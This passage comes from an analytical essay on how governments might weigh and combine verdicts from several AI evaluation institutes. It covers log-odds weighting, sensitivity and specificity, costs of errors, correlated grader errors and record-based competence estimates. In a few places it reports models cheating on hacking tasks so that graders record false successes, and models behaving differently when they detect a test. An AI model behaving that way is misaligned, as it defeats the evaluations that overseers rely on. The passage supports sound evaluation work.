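Two bodies at 0.6 would fail this test, since their combined odds are only 2.25. Even so, it may be better to keep weak members than to lose good ones. Baharad, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (2018) show in *Variable Competence and Collective Performance* that adding two coin-flippers to a panel of equally competent members harms a simple majority less than removing two of those members. For example, five bodies at 0.7 have a majority accuracy of 0.837. Adding two coin-flippers lowers it to 0.793, while removing two of the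 five lowers it to 0.784.

Another option is to take a majority vote among only the best few bodies. In Shapley and Grofman's group of five, a majority of the best three members is right 91.8% of the time, more often than the best member alone or a majority of all five. The number of bodies included can matter a great deal. Karotkin, in *Inferiority of restricted majority decision rules*, proved that for every group, one of these majority votes is the worst of all weighted rules. In Shapley and Grofman's group, it is the vote of all five.

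### Quality against quantity

These comparisons assume that each body's competence is fixed, but creating new bodies may weaken the old ones. People who can draw out a model's full abilities are scarce, and a country that opens an institute may hire them from another country's. Karotkin and Paroush (2003), in *Optimum committee size*, provide criteria and an algorithm for finding the best team size when competence falls as the team grows.

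Suppose one body with a competence of 0.9 could divide its staff among several equal, independent bodies that decide by majority. Three such bodies would match the original only if each had a competence of at least 0.804. Five would need 0.753 each, and nine would need 0.699. If the division left three bodies at 0.75 each, their majority would be right only 84.4% of the time, so keeping the staff together would be better.

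Grofman and colleagues give an approximate formula for the exchange rate between size and competence. If N members have a competence of p, a group whose members are less competent by x needs this many additional members to be equally accurate:

y = N × 0.25x(2p − 1 − x) / [p(1 − p)(p − x − 0.5)²]

For nine bodies with a competence of 0.7, it would take another 32 to offset a fall to 0.6. The number needed grows without limit as the weaker members' competence approaches 0.5.

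### Whether the gain is worth the cost

Pooling judgments may improve a decision, but not by enough to justify the extra money and time. Feld and Grofman consider only whether pooling improves the decision, and explicitly leave out the costs of enlarging a group. Adding evaluators to an AI evaluation takes computing time and staff, and may delay the model's release.

Let L be the cost of a wrong decision and c the cost of one additional evaluation. Commissioning n evaluations is worthwhile if the gain in accuracy multiplied by L is more than n × c. With a strongest body at 0.9:

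- two more evaluations by bodies at 0.7 are never worthwhile, because the gain is zero;
- three at 0.7 are worthwhile if an error costs more than about 300 times as much as an evaluation;
- nine at 0.7 are worthwhile above about 180 times;
- nine at 0.6 are worthwhile only above about 2,500 times.

Even the last of these ratios could be met for a model that might help somebody build a biological weapon, but probably not for most models.

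The gain per evaluation is larger with nine bodies at 0.7 accuracy than with three, so a larger addition can be worthwhile even when a small one isn't. The gain per evaluation must eventually fall, since accuracy cannot exceed 1. For juries, *Inquiry and deliberation in judicial systems* (2016) finds that returns become negligible at around 12 to 15 members, and gives a formula for the best size when each additional juror has a cost.

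Combining existing reports takes almost no effort, so a minister should use all the reports available. But new evaluations occupy testers who could be examining something else. If three institutes with a competence of 0.7 repeat the strongest body's test of one model, they add 0.01 to the expected number of correct decisions, and less if they share some of its mistakes. If they instead test three different models that nobody has examined, each raises the chance of a correct decision about its model from 0.5 to 0.7, so together they add 0.6.

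## Why a reported danger and a clean result carry different weight

The weights so far use a single competence, p, for each body, which assumes that it is equally accurate whether or not the danger is real. But an AI test can easily be much more accurate in one case than in the other. A body with little computing time may miss most of the dangerous abilities it looks for, yet almost never report one that isn't there. Its reports of danger then deserve far more weight than its clean results, which a single value of p cannot represent.

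### Two accuracies for each body

Sensitivity, written s here, is the probability that a body reports a danger when there is one. Specificity, written c, is the probability that it reports none when there is none. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, give the example of a doctor whose test over-diagnoses a condition. The doctor identifies most patients who have it (high sensitivity) but also diagnoses it in many healthy ones (low specificity).

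The likelihood ratio of a verdict is its probability if the danger is real divided by its probability if there is none:

- for a report of danger, s/(1 − c);
- for a clean result, (1 − s)/c.

These ratios multiply the prior odds, as in the earlier derivation, so the weight of a verdict is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. The weight is positive if the verdict favours danger and negative if it favours safety. If s and c both equal p, the two weights are ln(p/(1 − p)) and −ln(p/(1 − p)), so the log-odds weight is the special case in which a body's two verdicts are equally strong.

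The new formula also correctly gives zero weight to a clean result from the body that stops every run of "The Last Ones" too early. That body has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so its clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1.

### Why a miss is harder to detect than a false alarm

Testers who report that a model can break into a network can publish the record of the run for others to check or repeat, while testers who found nothing can only list what they tried. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues compare the usual limits on AI tests to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. They gave models between ten and a thousand times the usual number of tokens, and still describe their results as a lower bound because they used only simple methods that work on any task. Poor elicitation can also hide what a model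 is able to do. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, good elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

False alarms happen too, mostly because of faulty scoring. A model might find the answer online, or crash a server that it was supposed to break into, and an automatic grader would still record a success. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the US centre's old test records and found successes due to cheating in at least 0.3% of the records for one set of hacking tasks and 4.8% for another. Scoring can also affect the size of an estimate. METR (2026), an American non-profit evaluator, estimated that one model could complete tasks about 11 hours long if cheating counted as failure, and over 270 hours long if it counted as success.

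Reviewers can often catch a false alarm by reading the record of a run. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that AISI staff review records by hand before they publish any result. Reviewers are less able to catch a missed danger, because the record of a failed run may not show what a longer run or a better prompt would have achieved. A small body with careful reviewers could therefore have low sensitivity but high specificity.

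### A small body against a strong one

Suppose a strong body has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, while a small one has a sensitivity of 0.4 and a specificity of 0.99. With an even prior, the small body is right (0.4 + 0.99)/2 = 69.5% of the time. Its report of danger has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.01 = 40, and its clean result has a ratio of 0.6/0.99 = 0.61. The strong body's ratios are 9 for a report of danger and 1/9 for a clean result.

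If the small body reports a danger and the strong one reports none, the combined ratio is 40/9, so the evidence favours danger by about 4.4 to 1. If the small body instead had an accuracy of 0.7 on both kinds of case, its report would have a ratio of only 2.33, and the evidence would favour safety by about 3.9 to 1.

| Verdicts | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger, even prior | Probability of danger, 10% prior |
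|---|---|---|---|
| Both report danger | 360 | 99.7% | 97.6% |
| Only the strong body does | 5.45 | 84.5% | 37.7% |
| Only the small body does | 4.44 | 81.6% | 33.1% |
| Neither does | 0.067 | 6.3% | 0.7% |

When a danger is as likely as not beforehand and the two kinds of error are equally bad, the best rule is to conclude that there is a danger if either body reports one. This rule is right 91.6% of the time, compared with 90% for the strong body alone, so a second opinion can improve a decision. The earlier result, that the more accurate of two bodies should always decide alone, depends on each body being as accurate when there is a danger as when there is none.

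With a 10% prior, a single report of danger leaves the probability of danger below one half. The prior also affects which body is more accurate. When only one model in ten is dangerous, the small body is right 93.1% of the time and the strong body 90%, because most models are safe and the small body is better at recognizing safe ones. The small body is more accurate whenever the prior is below about 15%, but that would be a poor reason to rely on it alone, since it still misses 60% of real dangers.

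The example depends on the small body's very low rate of false alarms. If that rate rose above about 4.4% (a specificity below about 0.956), the strong body's clean result would outweigh the small body's report of danger. The 4.8% in Hamin and Edelman's records is above that threshold, but it is not quite a false-alarm rate, because some of the models that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly.

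A clean result from the small body is weak evidence. Clean results from five independent bodies like it would be needed to match one from the strong body. But one report of danger from a small body outweighs seven clean results from others like it.

Giving every body an equal vote ignores these differences. In *Is Diversity in Capabilities Desirable When Adding Decision Makers?*, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (2016) prove that, when both kinds of case are equally likely, adding two members who are equally accurate on both helps a simple-majority panel more than adding two with the same average accuracy who are better at one. For example, a panel of three bodies, each 0.7 accurate on both kinds of case, has a majority accuracy of 0.784. Adding two bodies like them raises it to 0.837, while adding two with a sensitivity of 0.41 and a specificity of 0.99 raises it only to 0.816.

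With the right weights, however, the panel with the two lopsided bodies is right 86.2% of the time, more often than five bodies with accuracy 0.7. The best rule for that panel is to conclude there is a danger if either newcomer reports one or all three original members do.

### When a clean result is strong evidence

A clean result is strong evidence if the test would probably have found the danger. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for tests that try to provoke harmful output. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to either 1% or 0.5% of prompts. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same clean result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3, because the test would probably come out clean in either case.

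Kaur concludes that a clean result outweighs a single reproduced failure when harmful answers are common enough. A 1% rate would produce about five failures in 520 prompts, so even a single failure favours the lower rate by nearly 7 to 1. This calculation is about how often a model does something. On whether the model can do it at all, Kaur agrees that one reproduced example is much stronger evidence than a clean result when the behaviour is rare.

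Kaur also warns against judging testers by how often they succeed. If testers find harm in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1/9. If they still find it in 90% of dangerous models but also in 85% of acceptable ones, the ratio is 2/3, and a clean result is almost worthless as evidence. To measure sensitivity, testers need a positive control, which is a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them. Even a good score on the control may mislead if the model under test behaves differently when it detects an evaluation.

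### Uneven priors and unequal costs

Nitzan and Paroush extended the weighted vote to uneven priors and unequal costs in 1984, while still giving each body a single competence. Let x be +1 for a body that reports a danger and −1 for one that reports none, let a be the prior probability of danger, and let M and F be the costs of a miss and a false alarm. The best rule is to act as though there is a danger if

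Σ w_i x_i + ln(a/(1 − a)) + ln(M/F) > 0

The prior and the relative harm of a miss and a false alarm thus each add a fixed weight to the decision, whatever the bodies report. These two weights can cancel out. If the prior is 10% and a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the decision depends only on the bodies' weights. They can also outweigh all the bodies combined. With two bodies whose accuracies are 0.9 and 0.7 and a prior of 50%, a government should act whatever they report if a miss does more than 21 times as much harm as a false alarm.

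Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, proved the general result, which also allows sensitivity and specificity to differ. In the version that Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove, each body has one voting weight,

w_i = ln[s_i c_i / ((1 − s_i)(1 − c_i))]

and the best rule is to act if Σ w_i x_i is at least

q = 2 ln[(1 − a)F/(aM)] + Σ ln[c_i(1 − c_i)/(s_i(1 − s_i))]

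This is equivalent to adding the log likelihood ratios, the log prior odds and ln(M/F), and acting if the total is at least zero. The weight w_i is the difference between the log likelihood ratios of a body's two possible verdicts, so it measures how much the total changes with that body's verdict. Statisticians call the quantity inside the logarithm in w_i the diagnostic odds ratio. The second part of q corrects for bodies that are better at one kind of case than the other.

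The two bodies in the table have almost the same voting weight w, 4.39 for the strong one and 4.19 for the small one, although their accuracies with an even prior are 90% and 69.5%. With an even prior and equal costs, q is −3.19, so one report of danger is enough. With a 10% prior, q rises to 1.21, and both bodies must report a danger.

### How costs change the decision

Acting is worthwhile if the expected harm from a miss exceeds the expected harm from a false alarm. This happens when the probability of danger is above F/(F + M), where F is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm from a miss. F and M affect this threshold but not the probability of danger. Doctors reason in the same way, as *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains. They may treat a patient for malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost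 certain of cancer before they begin chemotherapy.

For the strong and small bodies above, with a 10% prior:

| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Probability of danger that justifies acting | Reports of danger needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Both |
| 3 | 25% | Either |
| 100 | 1.0% | Either |
| 150 | 0.7% | None |

In the last row, the 0.7% chance of danger that remains after two clean results is still slightly too high. The government would need stronger evidence of safety before it could let the model go ahead.

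The size of the majority needed can also depend on how bad each kind of error is. With five bodies that are each right 80% of the time and an even prior, a simple majority is best if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a government should treat the model as safe only if at least four of the five bodies report no danger. If a miss is a hundred times as bad, all five should have to report no danger.

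Deference also becomes harder to justify as misses become more harmful relative to false alarms. If two bodies have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7 and the prior is even, the stronger one should decide alone only while a miss is less than about 3.9 times as harmful as a false alarm. Above that, a report of danger from the weaker body justifies acting even if the stronger one found nothing.

An evaluation body may already have accounted for these costs. For example, *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark, tunes its automated graders to minimise the share of unsafe answers they pass. Such tuning usually raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, which makes a report of danger weaker evidence and a clean result stronger evidence. A minister who knows both rates can correct for this and then apply the government's own costs.

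Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that a body that shares the government's goals cannot improve the decision by misreporting its findings if the best rule is used to combine verdicts. Under equal voting, misreporting sometimes helps. In one of their examples, a perfect expert and a slightly less accurate colleague have one vote each, and a tie goes to the answer that was more probable beforehand. If the colleague always votes for the less probable answer, the expert's vote decides every case, so the pair is never wrong.

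### Confidence and further testing

A government might refuse to release a model unless it is at least 95% sure that the model is safe, which means treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. With an even prior, a clean result from a body with a competence of 0.9 makes the government only 90% sure. In the earlier example, agreement from a body at 0.7 raised confidence to 95.5%, while disagreement lowered it to 79.4%. Whether the government can meet its standard therefore depends on the weaker body's verdict, even though that body never outvotes the stronger one. The two bodies agree 66% of the time, so the government could reach 95% confidence in about two thirds of cases, compared with none if it heard only from the stronger body.

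After a disagreement, the government could ask a third body. If the stronger body had found no danger, a clean result from the third would restore 95% confidence only if the third had a competence of at least 0.83.

Pauker and Kassirer introduced a general method in 1980 for doctors to decide whether another test is worthwhile. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes a lower probability of disease, below which a doctor should rule out the disease without testing, and an upper one, above which the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the test result could change the decision. If we ignore the cost of the test, the lower limit, expressed as odds, is the odds at which the doctor would treat divided by the likelihood ratio of a positive result. The upper limit uses the likelihood ratio of a negative result instead.

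If a government would act at a 50% probability of danger, a test by the strong body could change the government's decision when the probability before the test is between 10% and 90%. For the small body, the range is 2.4% to 62%. If the probability starts at 5%, a report of danger from the strong body would raise it only to 32%, while one from the small body would raise it to 68%, so only the small body's test could change the decision.

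## When evaluators share the same mistakes

All the calculations so far multiply the bodies' probabilities together, which is correct only if their errors are independent. AI evaluators can make the same mistake for several reasons. Two institutes that use the same public set of tasks will both go wrong if the answer key contains an error, or if the model saw the answers during training. Shared software such as Inspect can also cause common errors, as can a shared AI grader (a language model that marks the tested model's answers). If a developer briefs several evaluators and leaves out a setting that the model needs to perform well, they will probably all underrate the model.

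One body may also read another's report before it reaches its own verdict. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) point out in *When Is a Crowd Wise?* that people who can see one another's predictions make more similar ones, which can make the group less accurate.

Even evaluation bodies that have nothing in common can misjudge the same models, because some abilities are harder to find than others and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

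### Three bodies that count as one

Three independent bodies with a competence of 0.7 can outvote one at 0.9, which raises accuracy to 0.910. But if all three run the same pipeline, with the same tasks, software and grader, they always return the same verdict. Their combined odds of being right are 2.33 instead of 12.7, so they can never outvote the stronger body, whose odds are 9.

A minister who didn't know the three bodies shared a pipeline would weight each one separately at 0.85. Their total of 2.54 exceeds the strongest body's 2.20, so the minister would side with them whenever they disagreed with the strongest body. In effect, the minister would always follow the pipeline and be right only 70% of the time.

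The same thing happens on a larger scale if nine bodies are split into three blocs, each with its own pipeline. The nine then add only as much as three independent bodies would.

| Bodies alongside one at 0.9 | Accuracy the minister expects from separate weights | Accuracy with those weights | Accuracy with one weight per bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three at 0.7, one pipeline | 0.910 | 0.700 | 0.900 |
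| Nine at 0.7, three pipelines | 0.950 | 0.784 | 0.910 |

In both rows, the minister would have done better to ignore the weaker bodies than to count them as independent.

Most bodies share some of their methods but not all. A simple model has the three weaker bodies adopt a common result in a fraction λ of cases and judge independently in the rest. The correlation between any two bodies' errors is then also λ. All three are right with probability 0.343 + 0.357λ, and all three are wrong with probability 0.027 + 0.273λ. To outvote the strongest body, they need the first probability to be more than nine times the second, which requires λ to be below about 0.048. So if the three share a result in as few as one case in twenty, the minister should follow the strongest body whatever the other three report. Other patterns of sharing would give other thresholds, but the three add only one percentage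 point of accuracy even when they judge independently, so a little sharing can remove the gain.

To handle correlated errors, Shapley and Grofman recommend dividing the voters into blocs so that errors may be correlated within a bloc but not between blocs. One then finds the best voting rule inside each bloc, estimates how often the bloc is right under that rule, and gives the bloc the log-odds weight for that accuracy. They expect this to work well even if errors are slightly correlated between blocs.

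In the model above, the majority of three bodies with accuracy 0.7 is right between 70% and 78.4% of the time, depending on λ. The bloc's weight is therefore between 0.85 and 1.29, far below the total of 2.54 that the three would get if weighted separately. The method loses some information because it gives a unanimous bloc the same weight as a divided one.

### Links that improve a group's accuracy

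Shapley and Grofman also show that linked errors can make a majority more accurate. In their first example, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which one. They suggest that an opponent might have just enough resources to deceive or bribe one person. The other two are each right with probability r, independently of each other. If r is 0.9, each voter is right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is right 81% of the time, because it is right whenever the other two voters both are. With three independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority would be right only 64.8% of the time. The errors in the example are negatively correlated, meaning that when one voter is wrong, the others are more likely to be right, so the wrong voters seldom form a majority.

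On every question, at least one voter in this group is wrong, so a unanimous answer must be wrong. The best rule is therefore to follow the majority when the voters split and to reject their answer when they all agree, which is right 82% of the time. A weighted vote cannot follow this rule, because an extra vote for an answer never counts against that answer.

The second example has nine voters in three districts, with one deceived voter in each district. When every voter's overall competence is 0.6, a simple majority of the nine is right 88.6% of the time. Taking a majority within each district and then a majority of the districts is right 90.5% of the time. The two methods differ when two districts reach the right answer by two votes to one and all three voters in the third are wrong, because the right answer then wins two districts with only four of the nine votes. Reversing the verdict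 of any unanimous district raises the accuracy to 91.4%.

These examples are artificial, and a real panel of institutes is more likely to share errors than to avoid them. But the examples show that the best rule for dependent judges may not be a weighted vote. They also suggest that institutes could benefit from choosing methods with different weaknesses, so that one institute is likely to catch a model that another misses.

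By contrast, Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *The significance of independent decisions in uncertain dichotomous choice situations*, proved that independent voting is at least as good as any pattern of interdependence among individual decisions. The result can't extend to links like those in the three-voter example, which raise the group's accuracy while each voter's stays at 0.6. Copying is the easiest case to understand. Anyone who has the bodies' original verdicts can work out what they would have been if one body had copied another, so the originals must be at least as useful. This is a reason for each AI institute to record its verdict before reading anyone else's.

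### Combining numerical estimates

Many test results are numbers, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) showed how to combine two numerical estimates, using forecasts of airline passenger numbers as an example. They objected to the usual practice of picking the better forecast and discarding the other, because the discarded one nearly always contains some useful independent information.

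Let σ₁ be the typical size of the stronger estimate's errors (their standard deviation), σ₂ that of the weaker one's, and ρ the correlation between the two. Assume that neither estimate is too high or too low on average. If the weaker estimate gets a weight of w and the stronger one gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined estimate, which is its average squared error, is

V = (1 − w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

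Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The denominator is positive, so w is positive exactly when σ₁² is greater than ρσ₁σ₂, or

ρ < σ₁/σ₂

The weaker estimate should get a positive weight only if the correlation between the two estimates' errors is below the stronger estimate's error size divided by the weaker one's. If the stronger estimate has an error size of 1 and the weaker one has an error size of 2, the correlation must be below 0.5.

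| Correlation ρ | Best weight for the weaker estimate | Variance of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | −0.57 | 0.54 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |

The negative weights are easiest to explain when the correlation is 1. The weaker estimate's error is then always twice the stronger one's, in the same direction. If the stronger estimate is 10 hours and the weaker one is 12, the errors must be 2 and 4 hours, and the true value is 8 hours. The weaker estimate is useful because it contains a larger version of the stronger one's error.

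Using a negative weight in practice is risky. If someone uses a weight of −0.57 because they believe the correlation is 0.9, but it is really 0.5, the variance will be 1.98, about twice that of the stronger estimate alone. Mistakenly treating the estimates as independent does much less harm. It gives a weight of 0.2 and, at the same true correlation, a variance of 1.12. Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, warns physicists that once the best weight is negative, the uncertainty of the result depends strongly on the correlation, so they need to know the correlation accurately. Assuming a correlation of 1 isn't always cautious, since in the table it gives a variance of zero.

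Forecasters usually avoid the problem by setting negative weights to zero. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, write that this has merits but isn't optimal. They find that negative weights arise when forecasters combine highly correlated forecasts of similar accuracy, and that the estimated weights are then very imprecise. For an AI institute, zero seems the sensible choice, because nobody has a long enough record of its past errors to justify moving a second institute's estimate away from the first's.

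The formula also helps in choosing a second evaluator. Suppose the stronger body's error size is 1. Adding a second body with an error size of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.6 reduces the variance only to 0.99, while adding a less accurate one with an error size of 2 and no correlation reduces it to 0.80. Davis-Stober and colleagues similarly conclude that the best person to add to a group may be someone less skilled whose predictions differ from everyone else's. But truly different estimates are hard to find. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) note in *Forecast combinations* that forecasters usually work from overlapping information with similar methods, so their errors rarely cancel out.

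### Relying on one source when the links are unknown

Someone who knows the two error sizes but not the correlation might plan for the worst case. That case is a correlation of σ₁/σ₂, where the weaker estimate adds nothing, so its safest weight is zero.

There is a similar result for yes-or-no decisions, and it is the strongest formal argument for deference. It comes from de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, which they first circulated as "Robust Merging of Information". Their theorem applies when:

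- there are two possible states of the world, such as danger and no danger, and two possible actions;
- the decision maker knows the prior, the costs of each error and how accurate each source is in each state;
- the decision maker knows nothing about how the sources' errors are related;
- the decision maker chooses a rule in advance and judges it by its average result under the worst possible relationship.

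Under these conditions, no rule is better than using the source that is best on its own and ignoring the rest. If one source is strictly the best and every signal is possible in both states, all other rules are worse. Unlike the log-odds condition for deference, this result doesn't depend on how many other sources there are or how good they are. It also applies to sources whose sensitivity and specificity differ.

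De Oliveira and colleagues prove this by describing each source by what someone could achieve with it alone, measured by how often they would act when there is a danger and how often when there is none. Under the worst relationship between the sources, using them all together allows only mixtures of what the single sources allow. A mixture's average payoff can't exceed that of its best component, which comes from a single source.

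Ignoring this advice can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose one body has an accuracy of 0.9 and three others have 0.7 each, and the strongest body's verdict stands unless all three others disagree with it. If the bodies are independent, this rule is right 91.0% of the time. In the worst case, it is right only 63.3% of the time. The three weaker bodies are then all wrong together on 26.7% of models, all of which the strongest body judges correctly. On the 10% that the strongest body gets wrong, exactly one of the three is also wrong, so they never unanimously overrule its mistakes.

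Worst-case reasoning can be too cautious. In the earlier example of a strong body and a small one that rarely gives false alarms, acting on a report of danger from either was right 91.6% of the time, compared with 90% for the strong body alone. In the worst case, that rule is right 89.5% of the time. Worst-case reasoning would mean rejecting the rule, giving up a probable gain of 1.6 percentage points to avoid a possible loss of 0.5.

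The theorem also doesn't extend to three or more actions. De Oliveira and colleagues give the example of a health agency that must decide on treatments for Covid and flu. The agency knows how each disease relates to coughs and to fevers, but not how the two symptoms occur together. Using either symptom for both decisions guarantees a payoff of 15, while using coughs for the Covid treatment and fevers for the flu treatment guarantees 17. With two states, a robust rule needs at most one fewer source than there are actions. A government that can release, restrict or block a model might therefore need two evaluation bodies, if one is better at showing that a model is safe enough to release without restrictions and the other at showing that it is dangerous enough to block.

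Worst-case reasoning makes most sense when a minister has only the bodies' conclusions. A minister who can inspect their methods can find out whether they used the same tasks, software and graders, and who read whose report. The worst case above also requires an odd pattern that a shared bug is unlikely to produce, in which the weaker bodies make mistakes on the same questions when the strongest body is right, but on different questions when it is wrong. If the minister finds that the three pipelines are separate, ignoring all but one body would probably discard good evidence.

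But inspecting evaluators' methods can only reveal links visible in those methods, and experiments with AI graders show that errors can be correlated without an obvious link.

### How often AI graders make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one public leaderboard of four-option multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither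 company had announced any connection between them.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models and found that the more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes. When models acted as graders, they gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% against 41%.

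Kim and colleagues explain that a grader marks another model's wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. In a test of dangerous knowledge, such a grader would overestimate a weaker model's knowledge. Two institutes could easily make the same overestimate even if their graders came from different companies.

Researchers often express correlation as an effective number of independent judges. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, this is

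n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of judges cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many judges there are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer that most of 100 people gave counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Differences in question difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall in the majority's accuracy.

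On that set of questions, the majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar sets, the best judge beat the majority by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. Weighting the judges by their accuracy made almost no difference. This is weak evidence against weighting in general, because the judges' accuracies on the first set were all between 64% and 72%, so any sensible weights would have been nearly equal. The results favour deferring to the best judge, but Kohli points out that picking that judge requires knowing the correct answers.

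Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models, which had to choose the better of two responses. Their groups included both frontier models, the most capable available, and smaller open-weight models, which anybody can download. On one set of 400 pairs of responses, the results were:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
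|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 0.66 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.705 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.92 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 0.933 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 0.78 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 0.915 |

The GPT, Claude and Grok models come from three competing companies, yet all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight one averaged only 0.07, which is why the mixed group has the highest effective number. It was still less accurate than the three frontier models, because a simple majority vote counts weak and strong judges equally. On a second set of questions, where the frontier models had little advantage, the mixed group did best, at 71.3% accuracy against 68.0% for the three frontier models.

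Changing the instructions or the type of grader doesn't seem to stop evaluators from making the same mistakes. Kohli found that asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that mixing model families under a shared prompt did not make errors independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), errors were correlated even between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

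These figures describe graders marking single answers, but an institute's verdict also depends on its tasks, its elicitation and the people who check the records. The correlation between two institutes could be much lower than 0.56, or higher if they share tasks as well as graders. To measure it, the institutes would have to judge the same cases separately and compare their errors. Joint tests, such as the one by Singapore and South Korea discussed later, are an opportunity to do this. Kohli's estimate of the effective number stabilized after about 200 questions with known answers. That is a modest number for testing graders, but no government has 200 models whose dangers it knows for certain.

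## How to estimate accuracy when few answers are ever checked

Log-odds weights depend on each body's competence, which nobody knows. Counting how often each body has been right gives an estimate, but a short record is compatible with very different levels of competence.

### What twenty checked verdicts can show

Suppose somebody has checked 20 of a body's verdicts and found 18 correct. The natural estimate of its competence is 0.9, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.97. Its log-odds weight could therefore be anywhere from about 0.8 to 3.5.

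The first body's record of 18 out of 20 is consistent with a true competence of either 0.9 or 0.75, and this uncertainty can reverse the choice between deference and pooling. Suppose two other bodies each have a competence of 0.7, which gives them a combined weight of 1.69. The first body outweighs them, and should decide alone, if its competence is above 0.845. Otherwise, a simple majority of the three is best. If its true competence is 0.9, deference is right 90% of the time and a majority 86.8%. If it is 0.75, deference is right 75% of the time and a majority 80.5%.

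With m checked verdicts, the estimated weight of a body with competence p has a margin of error of roughly 1.96/√(m·p·(1 − p)). Bringing that margin down to 0.5 takes about 170 checked verdicts when the competence is 0.9, and about 1,550 when it is 0.99, because the estimate depends on counting mistakes and the more competent body makes very few.

Sensitivity and specificity are even harder to estimate, because each depends on only part of the record. If five of the 20 models were dangerous and the body caught four of them, the interval for its sensitivity runs from 0.38 to 0.96.

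### Error bounds for known competences

Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, first ask how reliable a weighted vote is when each body's accuracy is known. The vote is wrong when the bodies that are right hold no more than half of the total weight. On average they hold more than half, and the average excess over half is called the committee potential, Φ. An error therefore requires their weight to fall below its average by at least Φ.

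The usual tool for bounding such bad luck, Hoeffding's inequality, works badly for unequal judges. If one judge's competence approaches 1 while the others stay the same, the actual error rate approaches zero, but Hoeffding's bound on it approaches 0.61. Berend and Kontorovich instead use an inequality by Kearns and Saul, which takes account of how little a nearly perfect judge's accuracy varies from case to case. This gives the upper bound of e^(−Φ/2) mentioned earlier. They also prove that the probability of error is at least

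3 / (4[1 + e^(2Φ + 4√Φ)])

This lower bound is only 0.00007 for Shapley and Grofman's group of five, so it is even looser than the upper bound. *Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error* (Kontorovich and Avital, 2024) tightens both bounds and extends them to uneven priors and to judges whose sensitivity and specificity differ.

None of this helps much if we are unsure how accurate each body is. The body that was right in 18 of 20 cases might contribute anything from 0.17 to 1.6 to Φ.

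### Weights based on a record

When the competences are unknown, no rule is best in every case. If body 1 has a competence of 0.9 and two others have 0.6, no rule beats always following body 1. A rule based on their records will sometimes favor a weaker body because of an unlucky run. But always following body 1 works poorly if body 2 is the strong one. The choice of rule therefore depends on how long the records are and what one is willing to assume.

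Berend and Kontorovich compare three ways of setting the weight of a body that has been right k times out of m:

- The plug-in rule treats the observed frequency, k/m, as the true competence and uses its log-odds.
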